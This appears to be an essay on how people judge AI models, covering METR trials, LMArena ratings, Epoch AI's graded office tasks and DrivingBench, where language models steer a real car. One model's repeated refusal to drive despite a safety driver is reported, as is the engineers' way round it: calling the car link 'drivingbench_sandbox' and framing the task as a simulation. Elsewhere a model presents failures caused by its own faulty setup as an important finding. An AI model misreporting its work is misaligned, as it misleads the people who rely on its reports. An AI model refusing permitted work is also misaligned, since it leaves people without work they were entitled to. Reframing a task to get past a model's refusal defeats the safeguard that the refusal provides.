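People who use a model for real work rely on their sense of whether the work is going better. METR tested that sense in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or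 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

These developers were experts working in familiar code, with far more than an afternoon to form an opinion, and they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all. It is usually harder to tell whether one model helps more than its predecessor. The developers were estimating time and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way, so the trial doesn't show that people can't compare two answers in front of them. But someone who switches to a new model for a week also doesn't see how long the same tasks would have taken with the old one.

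The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Its raw results suggested speed-ups of 18% among developers who returned from the first trial and 4% among new recruits. METR (2026) considered these figures unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, so the sample was missing the people who expected to gain most from it. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree, *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

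Users report much larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between AI's perceived and measured effects. If so, what people have heard about AI affects how much they think it helps them.

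### Crowd voting

The website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, does vibe testing on a large scale, collecting the hundreds of comparisons that one person can't. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

The organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote, leaving ties aside, is

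1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chess ratings use the same curve. The share of votes a model should win depends only on the gap between its rating and its opponent's. A model rated 35 points higher should win 55% of votes, one rated 100 points higher should win 64%, and one rated about 240 points higher should win 80%.

A rating based on people's preferences is easier to explain than most composite indices. Anyone can follow "People preferred its answer 55 times out of 100", though it doesn't show what either model can do. Such a rating can also fail to separate close rivals. The marketing-data company Improvado noted that LMArena's ranking of agents put Fable 5.1 first, but with error bars that overlapped those of its rivals.

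Critics objected early on that voters favour presentation, since long answers with headings and bullet points tend to win. In 2024 the organisers introduced "style control", which includes length and formatting in the statistical model as separate influences on the vote. Several small models with polished answers then dropped in the ranking. Style control corrects only for the features of style that someone has thought to measure, which do not include charm.

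The effect of charm on rankings became an issue in April 2025, when Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick had placed second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between paired answers. Meta had tuned the ranked version, an experimental one, for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. The organisers said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They tightened the rules and published more than 2,000 of the paired answers for people to inspect.

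Later that month Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured big companies. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 launch, and that a few large developers received most of the voting data. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best result will tend to publish a score raised by luck. Among 27 equally good versions, the top score is on average about two standard errors too high.

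The organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that a developer who submits fewer versions than another is not being treated unfairly. New votes after release should reduce the effect of a lucky start, but they can't undo any advantage a company gains by learning what voters like.

Even a fair vote measures only what voters can judge. A visitor can tell which of two birthday poems is funnier, but probably not which of two long proofs contains an error. Such a visitor is in the same position as Goedecke's weak chess player, and adding votes from more people who can't tell won't settle the question.

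### What careful human judgement can find

People can detect differences between models in a well-organised comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR could measure the program's speed, so it didn't have to rely on participants' impressions of the models. However, the pilot used only one task, and METR presents the result as a trial of the method.

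Experts can grade results that no instrument can measure. Epoch AI argued for this early in 2026. It proposed choosing tasks that people do at work, judging the AI's attempts by eye, and repeating the exercise regularly. Its researcher Anson Ho began with tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

In October Epoch AI extended the test to the rest of its office. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

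In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked each piece of work against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, somebody still has to find and fix the faults, and the requirements a model misses may be the difficult ones.

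In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A casual user might well have been impressed by the report, because recognizing that the finding was worthless required knowing how such experiments go wrong.

In the November round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models on Epoch's own work, with grading by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

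An overall index can hide a gap in one skill because it combines different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Office work also calls for judgement about what matters and what to leave out, which few benchmarks grade.

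The 17-point gap between the two models is uncertain. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and the models might rank differently on tasks from a law firm or a hospital.

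Mollick's trust in practised users therefore has some support, but Epoch's graders also had fixed tasks, a written standard and enough expertise to recognise bad work that looked good. Someone who tries a new model for an evening usually has none of these, and will notice an improvement only if it is large or is in something they already know how to judge.

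## DrivingBench, a test in which language models drive a Toyota

Most attempts in DrivingBench ended with the car crossing a line of cones and heading for the kerb. Anyone can recognise that failure, whereas Epoch AI's graders relied on their knowledge of the job to recognise bad work. But the videos don't show why one model finished and three others failed. Aditya Ramabadran, Simon Mahns and Tobias Gessler, colleagues at the AI mathematics start-up Axiom Math, created the test. Gault reported that they announced it online on 21 September 2026.

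### The car and its safety driver

The engineers rented a 2022 Toyota Corolla without telling the rental company what they planned to do with it. They mounted a comma four on the windscreen. This device, which costs $999 according to 新智元, adds hands-free driving to an ordinary car. It contains cameras and a small computer, and it plugs into the car's internal network so it can steer, accelerate and brake. It runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that normally plans the car's path itself. The engineers modified openpilot to follow directions from a language model instead.

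A laptop in the car ran the harness, which was Codex for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1, and the code editor Cursor for Grok 4.6. The models ran on remote servers, so pictures and commands travelled through a phone's hotspot.

One of the engineers sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, with a foot over the brake. Because openpilot doesn't move a stationary car until someone presses a button on the steering wheel, the safety driver pressed it after the model sent its first command. After that, the driver had to brake only if the car left the course or was about to hit something, and braking ended the attempt. The software rejected any requested speed above 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h, or 8 mph). It would also have shut the system off if the car had stayed above 6 m/s for half a second, but the car never reached 3 m/s.

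### From camera image to steering wheel

The model drives by calling three tools:

- **observe** returns the latest pictures from a narrow and a wide-angle camera, the age of the pictures, the car's speed and steering angle, and the time left on the current command.
- **set_motion** makes the car move. The model chooses a direction (left, right or straight), a steering percentage from 0 to 100, a speed from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s and a duration from 5 to 60 seconds. It also gives a reason in about thirty words.
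- **stop_now** brakes immediately.

Only one command runs at a time. A new command replaces the current one, and the car brakes if the current one runs out of time before another arrives. The written reason has no effect on the car but goes into the record, where the engineers can compare what the model wrote about the scene with what the camera showed.

On its third attempt, Fable approached a right-hand corner and sent a command to steer right at 30% and drive at 1.2 m/s for 12 seconds. Its stated reason was that the lane ahead bent right and a gentle turn would keep the car in the middle.

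The laptop sent the command to a controller on the comma four, which converted the percentage into a steering-wheel angle. A value of 100% means 180°, so 30% means 54°. openpilot calculated how tight a curve that angle should produce and turned the wheel with the car's power-steering motor, while a separate control loop brought the car up to the requested speed. As 钛媒体 pointed out, the model did not itself set the force on the steering wheel or the pressure on the brakes.

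A standard formula, the bicycle model, gives a rough idea of what the command did. It treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel:

R = L / tan(θ / k)

Here R is the radius of the turn, L is the distance between the axles (2.7 m on a Corolla), θ is the angle of the steering wheel, and k is how many degrees the steering wheel must turn to move the front wheels by one degree. Ramabadran and colleagues found that k = 13.9 fitted their measurements best. With the steering wheel at 54°, the radius is about 40 m. In 12 seconds at 1.2 m/s, the car would travel about 14 m and turn only 21°, too little for the corner ahead, which led into an aisle running across the parking lot. The safety driver braked with the car pointing at a planted island.

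Full steering would have turned the car much faster, but the wheel usually reached about 130° when a model commanded 180°, which gives a turning radius of about 16 m.

### The course and the instructions

The engineers had ChatGPT and Grok agents search satellite maps for a site, according to 新智元. They chose a Bay Area parking lot and laid out a lane with small multicoloured cones and some tall orange ones. From above, the route looks like a backwards U. It starts with a left turn, runs up a long aisle, turns right across the lot, and turns right again into a final aisle, which ends at a 7 by 5 m parking space surrounded by blue cones. The route is 127 m long up to that space, measured along the middle of the lane.

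Every model received the same prompt of fewer than 600 words. It described the shape of the lot and told the model to stay between the cones and park among the blue ones. It explained how the tools worked and that distance along the course counted first and time second. It warned that the car was wider than it looked in the pictures and would keep moving while the model was reasoning. It advised the model to steer mostly at 30%, 60% or 100% and not to be afraid of sharp turns. The prompt contained no map and didn't specify which cones marked which edge of the lane.

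The engineers had revised this wording and the tools many times, partly because GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive a real car. When told that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake, it refused sooner. Calling the task a simulation worked for some models until they concluded from the pictures that the car was real. The engineers then removed most mentions of a physical vehicle and named the connection to the car "drivingbench_sandbox", after the programmers' term for a safe testing area. After that, every model drove on every attempt. 新智元 reported that Astra had agreed to drive only about a quarter of the time before the change, and credited the new name. Ramabadran and colleagues don't think any single word made the difference.

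Each trial was one continuous chat, so the model could look back at everything it had seen and written. It had up to three attempts, and the trial ended early if it finished the course. After a failure, the engineers drove the car back to a marked starting line and straightened its wheels. They then sent a fixed message asking the model to reflect on how it had done, why the attempt might have ended and what it could do better. They didn't tell it what had gone wrong, so it had to work that out from its own pictures and commands. They used a second fixed message to give it another attempt.

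### How the test measures progress

The main score is the furthest point along the centreline that the car reached while it was within 4 m of the line, as a share of the full length:

progress = s / 127 m

where s is the distance along the centreline to that furthest point. In its third attempt, Fable drove 73.7 m in all, but its furthest point was about 57 m along the line, so it scored 45%.

The engineers calculated the car's progress from the comma four's GPS, which reported a typical accuracy of 0.9 m. If the car strays more than 4 m from the centreline, its progress stops counting until it comes back. Driving the wrong way adds nothing. Each new GPS reading can add at most 20 m, so a car can't gain half the course by cutting across from one arm of the U to the other.

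The 4 m limit roughly matches the lane, which was 8 m wide according to 新智元. Raising it to 5 or 6 m would not change the ranking. A limit of 3 m would have cut Astra's first attempt from 49% to 17%, because the car swung up to 5.4 m from the centreline before it recovered.

A car that reaches the finish zone scores 100%, even if it parks badly. Lower scores are no easier to interpret than SWE-bench percentages, because some stretches of the course are much harder than others. The first corner stopped most attempts within about 15 m, but a model that got round it could gain another 30 points or more along the aisle. Fable's car got round the first corner and failed at the next one, as anyone can see on the video. Its score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that it drove nearly half as well as a model that finished.

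### One finish in eleven attempts

The four trials ran one after another, with each model set to a medium amount of reasoning. Tokens are the small units of text or image data that companies charge for.

| Model | Harness | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | not needed | 7.8 million | $9.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% | 3.6 million | $3.95 |
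| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% | 1.0 million | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1.6 million | $1.05 |

Counting only first attempts would not change the ranking, but the lower places mean little, since Grok's best attempt got about 6 m further than Sol's and both ended at the same corner. The gap between the two OpenAI models is much more striking because they used the same harness and tools.

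Ramabadran and colleagues give three times for Astra's successful attempt, all measured from when the system accepted its first command. The car entered the finish zone after 4 minutes 44 seconds. Astra then manoeuvred inside the zone and called stop_now at 5:05. The safety driver switched openpilot off at 5:22, which is the official finish time. The 4:44 time is the fairest to compare with the engineers' estimate that a person would need well under a minute. At the test's speed limit of 3.5 m/s, a perfect run would take about 36 seconds.

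The car averaged 0.42 m/s (1.5 km/h) over the whole attempt. It stood still for about a third of the time and averaged roughly 0.64 m/s when moving. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo*, described short, deliberate lurches at the speed of a patient pedestrian, though the car was probably slower than that. The 134.7 m that Walford gave as the length of the course is actually the distance Astra drove, including its detours from the centreline and its manoeuvres in the finish zone.

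The successful attempt alone cost $7.74. According to 新智元, Astra used 6.6 million tokens, of which only 4,678 were output. Almost all the rest were input, because the model reprocessed the whole chat, including old pictures, at every step. Longer attempts therefore cost more, and the costs for Grok and Sol were low partly because they failed early.

Walford's article of 5 October still listed the same four models. The table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The engineers plan to test more models and give each several independent trials.

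### Driving on old pictures

The models in DrivingBench got still pictures rather than the continuous view a human driver has, and the car could travel several metres between the latest picture and the next command. The engineers deliberately made this delay, called latency, part of the test.

DrivingBench measured how long each model took to send a motion command after its previous tool call, often a look through the cameras. The models spent most of this time reasoning.

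| Model | Median delay | Commands sent while the previous one was still running | Share of time the car was moving, by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 4 of 30 | 85%, 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 1 of 6 | 42%, 46%, 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 0 of 5 | 35%, 39%, 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 0 of 12 | 45%, 15%, 27% |

By the time one of Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically driven about 4 m, nearly the length of a Corolla, since the camera took the latest picture the model had seen. A model that can't reason faster can shorten this distance by driving more slowly. In 5 seconds, a car covers 7.5 m at 1.5 m/s but only 3 m at 0.6 m/s.

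In Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 m in the 17 seconds between the last picture and the last command. The command reduced the steering from 60% to 30% to keep the car between two lines of cones, but the picture no longer showed the car's current position, and the car crossed the line.

A slow model can avoid this by letting each command run out, so that the car waits while the model reasons. Fable mostly drove this way. In its second attempt, the car was moving for only 15% of the 190 seconds. Fable once acted on a picture 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 m since the picture was taken, so the delay did little harm beyond wasting time.

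But stopping also makes it harder to turn. openpilot steers only once the car is rolling, so after a stop the car starts off nearly straight. From rest, the steering wheel typically took 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. Near a corner, this delay can cause the car to run over the cones.

To keep the car rolling instead, a slow model has to send long commands. Grok typically took 18 to 29 seconds between commands, depending on the attempt. At 1 m/s, each command would have had to cover 18 to 29 m without correction, on a course whose first corner came within 15 m. At the minimum speed of 0.5 m/s, the distance would have been 9 to 14 m, which might have been manageable on a straight but was still risky in a turn.

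Latency doesn't explain the ranking, though. Sol reasoned almost as fast as Astra and came last, while Fable was the slowest and came second. Sol's main problem was misreading the scene.

### Why ten attempts failed

Eight of the ten failures happened at the first corner, where the car had to keep a diagonal line of cones on its left to stay in the lane. The models could see the cones in the pictures but repeatedly chose the wrong side of the line. Fable crossed the line on its first two attempts and wrote after the second, "I picked the wrong side of the boundary again."

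Sol made the same mistake for a different reason. In its second attempt, it assumed that a green cone marked the left edge of the lane and a red cone marked the right, and it aimed between them. According to 新智元, both cones were on the same edge, so the car drove straight over it. The prompt described the cones as multicoloured but gave a meaning only to the blue ones, which were at the finish.

In other cases the model read the scene roughly correctly but committed to a course too early. In its first attempt, Astra rounded the first corner, drove along the aisle, judged that the car was in line with the lane, and sped up to 1.5 m/s, but the lane ahead bent to the right. By the time Astra commanded full right steering, the car was too close to the edge to make the turn, and it drifted left over the cones towards a planted island. Astra wrote afterwards that it had "declared the car aligned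 too early."

A correct command can also fail if it comes too late for the car to respond. On its first attempt, Sol commanded a left turn at the first corner, but two seconds later the wheel had reached only about 1% of its range, so the car kept going nearly straight. The wheel was at about 17% when Sol last checked, and the safety driver braked soon afterwards. Sol had not left enough room for a car that turns slowly and widely.

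Several of these causes often affected the same attempt. Fable's 30% turn was too gentle, and Fable had also sent it 20 seconds after its last picture. The engineers based their explanations partly on what the models wrote, and a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice. But the cars' recorded paths, speeds and steering angles support their general account. They show, for example, that Sol drove straight on where the course turned left.

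### What changed between attempts

After its first attempt, Astra wrote that it should move in shorter steps near bends and islands, at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s. In its second attempt it kept to that speed throughout.

| GPT-6 Astra | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds it asked for | 0.7–1.5 m/s | 0.5–0.8 m/s |
| Distance driven | 67.3 m | 134.7 m |
| Duration | 1 min 18 s | 5 min 22 s |
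| Observations | 13 | 33 |
| Distance per observation | 5.2 m | 4.1 m |
| Commands | 8 | 24 |
| Distance per command | 8.4 m | 5.6 m |

Ramabadran and colleagues cite the rise from 13 observations to 33 as part of the improvement. Most of that rise occurred because the second attempt lasted longer. Astra looked less often than before, about once every 10 seconds instead of every 6. But the car was moving more slowly, so it covered less ground between looks. It also covered a third less ground between commands, so mistakes had less room to grow.

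Astra also did not learn to keep the car moving smoothly. According to the engineers' records, it sent only 2 of the 23 commands that followed another before the previous one ran out, although 新智元 reported that it did so every time. The car often stood still while Astra decided what to do next. By 新智元's count, 20 of its 24 commands used full steering.

Having seen the first half of the course before must have helped Astra, but it can't explain Astra's success in the second half. Astra had never driven that half, because its first attempt ended at the turn into the cross aisle, yet the slower method also worked on its two right turns and parking space.

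Grok and Sol also described their mistakes accurately, but this hardly changed their results. After its second attempt, Grok wrote, "Overlap every command. Replace while several seconds remain." In the third, both of its follow-up commands arrived after the previous one had expired and the car had stopped. Grok explained one of them as replacing the old command before it ran out, but the old command had expired more than six seconds earlier, according to 新智元. To overlap its commands, Grok needed each one to last longer than the time it took to prepare the next, which was about 18 seconds in that attempt.

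Sol began its third attempt by correctly stating that colour was irrelevant and that it would treat the continuous line of cones as the left edge of the lane. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead, and the car crossed the line at almost the same place as before. The equipment made things worse by accelerating the car to 2.8 m/s when Sol had asked for 1 m/s, but the car would have crossed the line at any speed because it was going straight at a corner.

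The engineers call this a knowing–doing gap, a term from earlier research on language models in games. It means that a model can state the right rule and still act against it. Sol had explained its mistake correctly, so someone reading only the chat would have expected it to do much better in its third attempt.

Fable was between these extremes. After two failures it worked out which side of the diagonal line the lane was on, said it would keep the line on its left, and sent four commands at full left steering. The car got round the corner and up the long aisle. But after its second attempt Fable had also written that the car turned more sharply than expected and planned to use 30% steering by default, and it used 30% at the next corner.

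## What people concluded from the drive

Few people have gone through the drive command by command. Most heard about it from a news report or saw the film at the top of the project's website. The drive took more than five minutes and the film lasts 68 seconds, so the footage must have been cut, sped up, or both.

Reporters mostly managed to tell lay readers what the car did and how hard that was, as one would expect if an everyday task has a visible outcome and a familiar difficulty. They had much more trouble explaining what the drive implied about the models. News reports are only indirect evidence of what the public thought, because reporters could also read the engineers' documents, but the reports show which mistakes were easy to make.

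### What reporters got right and wrong

Almost all the coverage reported the main result. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Учёные «посадили за руль Toyota» флагманские ИИ-модели*, told Russian readers that only one model reached the finish and that most attempts ended at the first turn. Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026) also mentioned the very low speed and the person behind the wheel. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ посадили за руль настоящей Corolla. До финиша добралась только GPT-6 Astra*, gave the time and the number of tokens. In early October, Karal (2026) reported the news in Turkey in *Yapay zeka Toyota Corolla kullandı*, and Kowal (2026) reported it in Poland in *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód*. Kowal's short article also repeated the engineers' warning that they had not set out to show that language models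 are ready to drive.

*Токенский дрифт* (Хамадеев, 2026) best explains why the drive was news. Хамадеев, a physicist who writes about AI, contrasted the general-purpose model and its two cameras with Waymo's array of cameras, radar and laser sensors.

Reporters were most often right that only one model finished and that a person kept a foot over the brake. Both facts were in the engineers' short announcement of the test on X. The announcement didn't include their estimate that a person would need well under a minute, and reports often omitted it. Kowal, 新智元 and 钛媒体 all gave Astra's time of 5 minutes 22 seconds without the estimate, though 新智元 did compare the car with an old man strolling in the park, who would walk three times as fast. Karal called the course tough, but it was tough only by the models' standards and wouldn't challenge a sixteen-year-old.

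Several reports also contained factual errors:

| Report | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Позняковская | Eight of eleven runs ended in crashes | The safety driver braked in ten runs, and the engineers reported no collisions |
| Gault | Grok, Sol and Fable drove only a few metres | Their shortest run was 14.4 m, and Fable's third was 73.7 m |
| Хамадеев | Nine runs failed at the first turn | Eight did |
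| Gault, Walford | The chatbot ran on a laptop | The harness ran on the laptop, and the models ran on remote servers |
| Hi-News.ru | Neural networks drove a real car for the first time | Neural networks trained to drive had steered real vehicles since the 1980s |

Most of these errors would do readers little harm, but reporting that the car crashed in eight of eleven runs makes it sound more dangerous than reporting that a person stopped it in eight. Позняковская may have counted every failure at the first corner as a crash, since eight runs ended there. That would be an easy mistake to make, because a note on the DrivingBench leaderboard reads "a collision keeps the progress reached before it", and the message the models received after each failure included a collision as a likely cause. The car drove over lines of small cones in some runs, so the statement that there were no collisions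 is true only if cones don't count.

Another common claim, that the models had never learned to drive, is uncertain. The subheading of Gault's article read "no prior training data". Ramabadran and colleagues wrote only that the models had *likely* had no training specific to driving, since they can't inspect the data that OpenAI and the other companies used. Хамадеев pointed to OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training material, which includes at least a million hours of video on many subjects. Some of that video surely shows people driving, so Astra's training probably included a good deal of traffic footage, even if none of the training was specific to driving.

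### A driving licence, and the end of Tesla's advantage

On 25 September, four days after the engineers' announcement, 新智元 published its article declaring that GPT-6 had passed "Subject 2", the closed-course stage of the Chinese driving test. Candidates at this stage have to reverse into a bay and park parallel to the kerb. DrivingBench gave the models no way to reverse, so Astra could not have attempted either exercise.

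钛媒体 corrected the claim two days later. It said the drive was not a licence test and warned against comparing 134.7 metres with the work of a robotaxi. The parking lot had no other traffic, pedestrians or signals, whereas a self-driving car has to react within milliseconds and handle a huge variety of rare situations. 钛媒体 described Astra, roughly correctly, as an extremely slow driver that takes seconds to react but understands part of its surroundings.

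Car companies have assumed that self-driving requires enormous amounts of driving data, and Tesla has nearly 12 billion miles of it from its customers' cars. Astra finished the course without special training on such data. 新智元 reasoned that if general intelligence is enough for driving, Tesla's data may lose its value, and whoever has the most capable general model may get self-driving with little extra work.

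Tesla's data is most valuable for events that the parking-lot drive didn't include, such as a child running into the road or a lorry shedding its load, so the drive can't show whether a general model would handle them. It does suggest that a model can learn the basics, such as telling where a lane goes and steering along it, without a carmaker's data. That could make some of the data less valuable. By 新智元's own account, Waymo and Nvidia were already training general models on driving to make EMMA and Alpamayo 1.

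新智元 was also more cautious in the body of the article than in the headline. It put the cost of Astra's drive at $92 a mile, about 500 times the price of the petrol, and called driving by a remote model a stunt for enthusiasts. It expected any practical version to transfer the large model's abilities to a small one inside the car.

Other people drew equally large conclusions. The Tesla enthusiast who blogs as Whole Mars Catalog predicted that separate driving models and language models would disappear, leaving only general intelligence. Bojan Tunguz, a former Nvidia data scientist, was not surprised. He had been saying for years that unsupervised self-driving would arrive as a by-product of general AI, so the drive fitted a view he already held. In France, the headline of *GPT-6 Astra boucle un parcours de près de 130 m*, on the programmers' site Developpez.com, presented the drive as a sign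 that language models could lead to level 5 automation. A level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions, with nobody ready to take over.

Позняковская told readers that AI couldn't manage even a Corolla. These writers were discussing the same eleven runs and broadly agreed about which models finished, but they disagreed about what finishing or failing implies.

### Skills that go together in people

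Short tests work well for judging a broad ability in people. A British driving examiner, for example, watches about forty minutes of driving and on that basis allows someone to drive for decades.

A small calculation shows what makes such a judgement possible. Suppose half of all learners are ready for quiet streets. Of those who are ready, 90% can get through a cone course, and of those who aren't, 30% can. The probability that a learner who gets through is ready is then

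(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

For a learner who fails, the same calculation gives 0.125. These numbers are invented, but everyone who has taught a teenager to drive has some sense of the real ones. Nobody has a comparable sense for language models. If models that couldn't handle a street get through the cones as often as models that could, finishing the course is no evidence that a model can drive on a street, and the probability stays at 50%. A viewer who uses the human numbers anyway will become more confident without good reason.

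The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He distinguished performance, how well a system does a particular task, from competence, the wider ability people would assume in a person who did the task that well. His example was software that could label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it and whether it is edible, but the software of 2017 lacked this knowledge.

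The example is out of date, because the models that drove the Corolla could answer all of those questions, but the distinction still applies to them. On its last run, Fable correctly described the lane ahead as bending right, then chose a turn far too gentle to follow it. A person who can see a bend and knows how a car steers would rarely make that mistake.

The engineers cited an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts but lacked a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained the difference by evolution. Animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because people are not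 very good at it. Moravec expected the gap to close, and in the same book he predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years.

The paradox is a reason not to judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people, but it doesn't provide a better measure. People remember the tasks that fit it and overlook those that don't. Copying out a telephone number, for example, is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. So viewers can't assume that whatever people find hard is easy for a model.

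A model's abilities are also related to each other. Terminal-Bench 4, the harder benchmark of tasks typed into a computer, ranked the four models Astra, Fable, Sol, Grok. The driving test ranked them Astra, Fable, Grok, Sol, so only the last two changed places. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four models would agree at least this closely one time in six. Still, it fits Mollick's view that different benchmarks track some common ability, and a viewer who concluded that Astra was the strongest of the four overall could well be right.

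A viewer can't judge from the drive how capable a model is at other tasks. Sol never got round a corner that a learner would manage, yet it completed more than a third of those computer tasks, which most people wouldn't know how to begin. It is reasonable to infer from the drive that Astra is probably better than Sol at other things too, but Sol's failure at the corner is not a good reason to distrust it with a spreadsheet.

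### How people generalise about AI

Researchers have tested these inferences, though with written questions rather than cars. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants a question and told them whether a person or a model had answered it correctly. They then asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent ways that software can learn to predict.

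MIT News reported that the study's participants were good at this when the answers came from a person and much worse when they came from a model. They also changed their minds more after a model's wrong answer than after a right one. If people react to driving the same way, nine failures by three well-known models may have influenced them more than Astra's finish.

The researchers also considered what would happen if people used each model only for questions they expected it to get right. When mistakes had serious consequences, a stronger model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one. Its good answers encouraged people to trust it with other questions, including some it got wrong, while a weaker model's obvious failures discouraged them from relying on it. An impressive demonstration could mislead people in the same way. Someone who has watched Astra park a car may trust it with a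 task that looks easier but isn't easier for Astra.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that subjects took an AI's failure on a task that people find easy as strong evidence that it was poor overall, and its success on a task that people find hard as strong evidence that it was good. This reasoning is sensible when judging a person, but it misled the subjects about the AI and could lead them to make the wrong decision about whether to use it.

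Dreyfuss and Raux found the same tendency outside the laboratory, among potential users of a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Some saw an unhelpful answer close to what they might have expected from a person, while others saw an equally unhelpful answer that was less like a person's. The second kind reduced trust considerably more, and people were less likely to use the chatbot afterwards. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that making an AI seem human can backfire, because people then judge it even more by human standards. Putting a language model in the driver's seat of a family car may also make it seem human.

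*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan, argues that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A good examiner picks questions that expose those misunderstandings. If a model misunderstands in other ways, it can pass the same exam without the understanding that a pass would show in a person.

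To find out how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. One model explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Those models are much weaker than the ones tested in the Corolla, so the 40% figure is out of date, but Sol made a similar mistake on its third run, when it stated the right rule about the cones and then broke it.

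Professionals can be misled too, even in their own work. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. It helped them on most tasks. But the researchers had also designed one business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, although it looked no harder to consultants than the others. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those with AI.

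All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. People may also have become better at judging AI now that so many use it. But hardly anyone has experience of how a language model drives, so viewers of the video had little to compare it with except human driving.

### The desert race of 2004

新智元 compared Astra's drive with the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the US military's research agency held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning.

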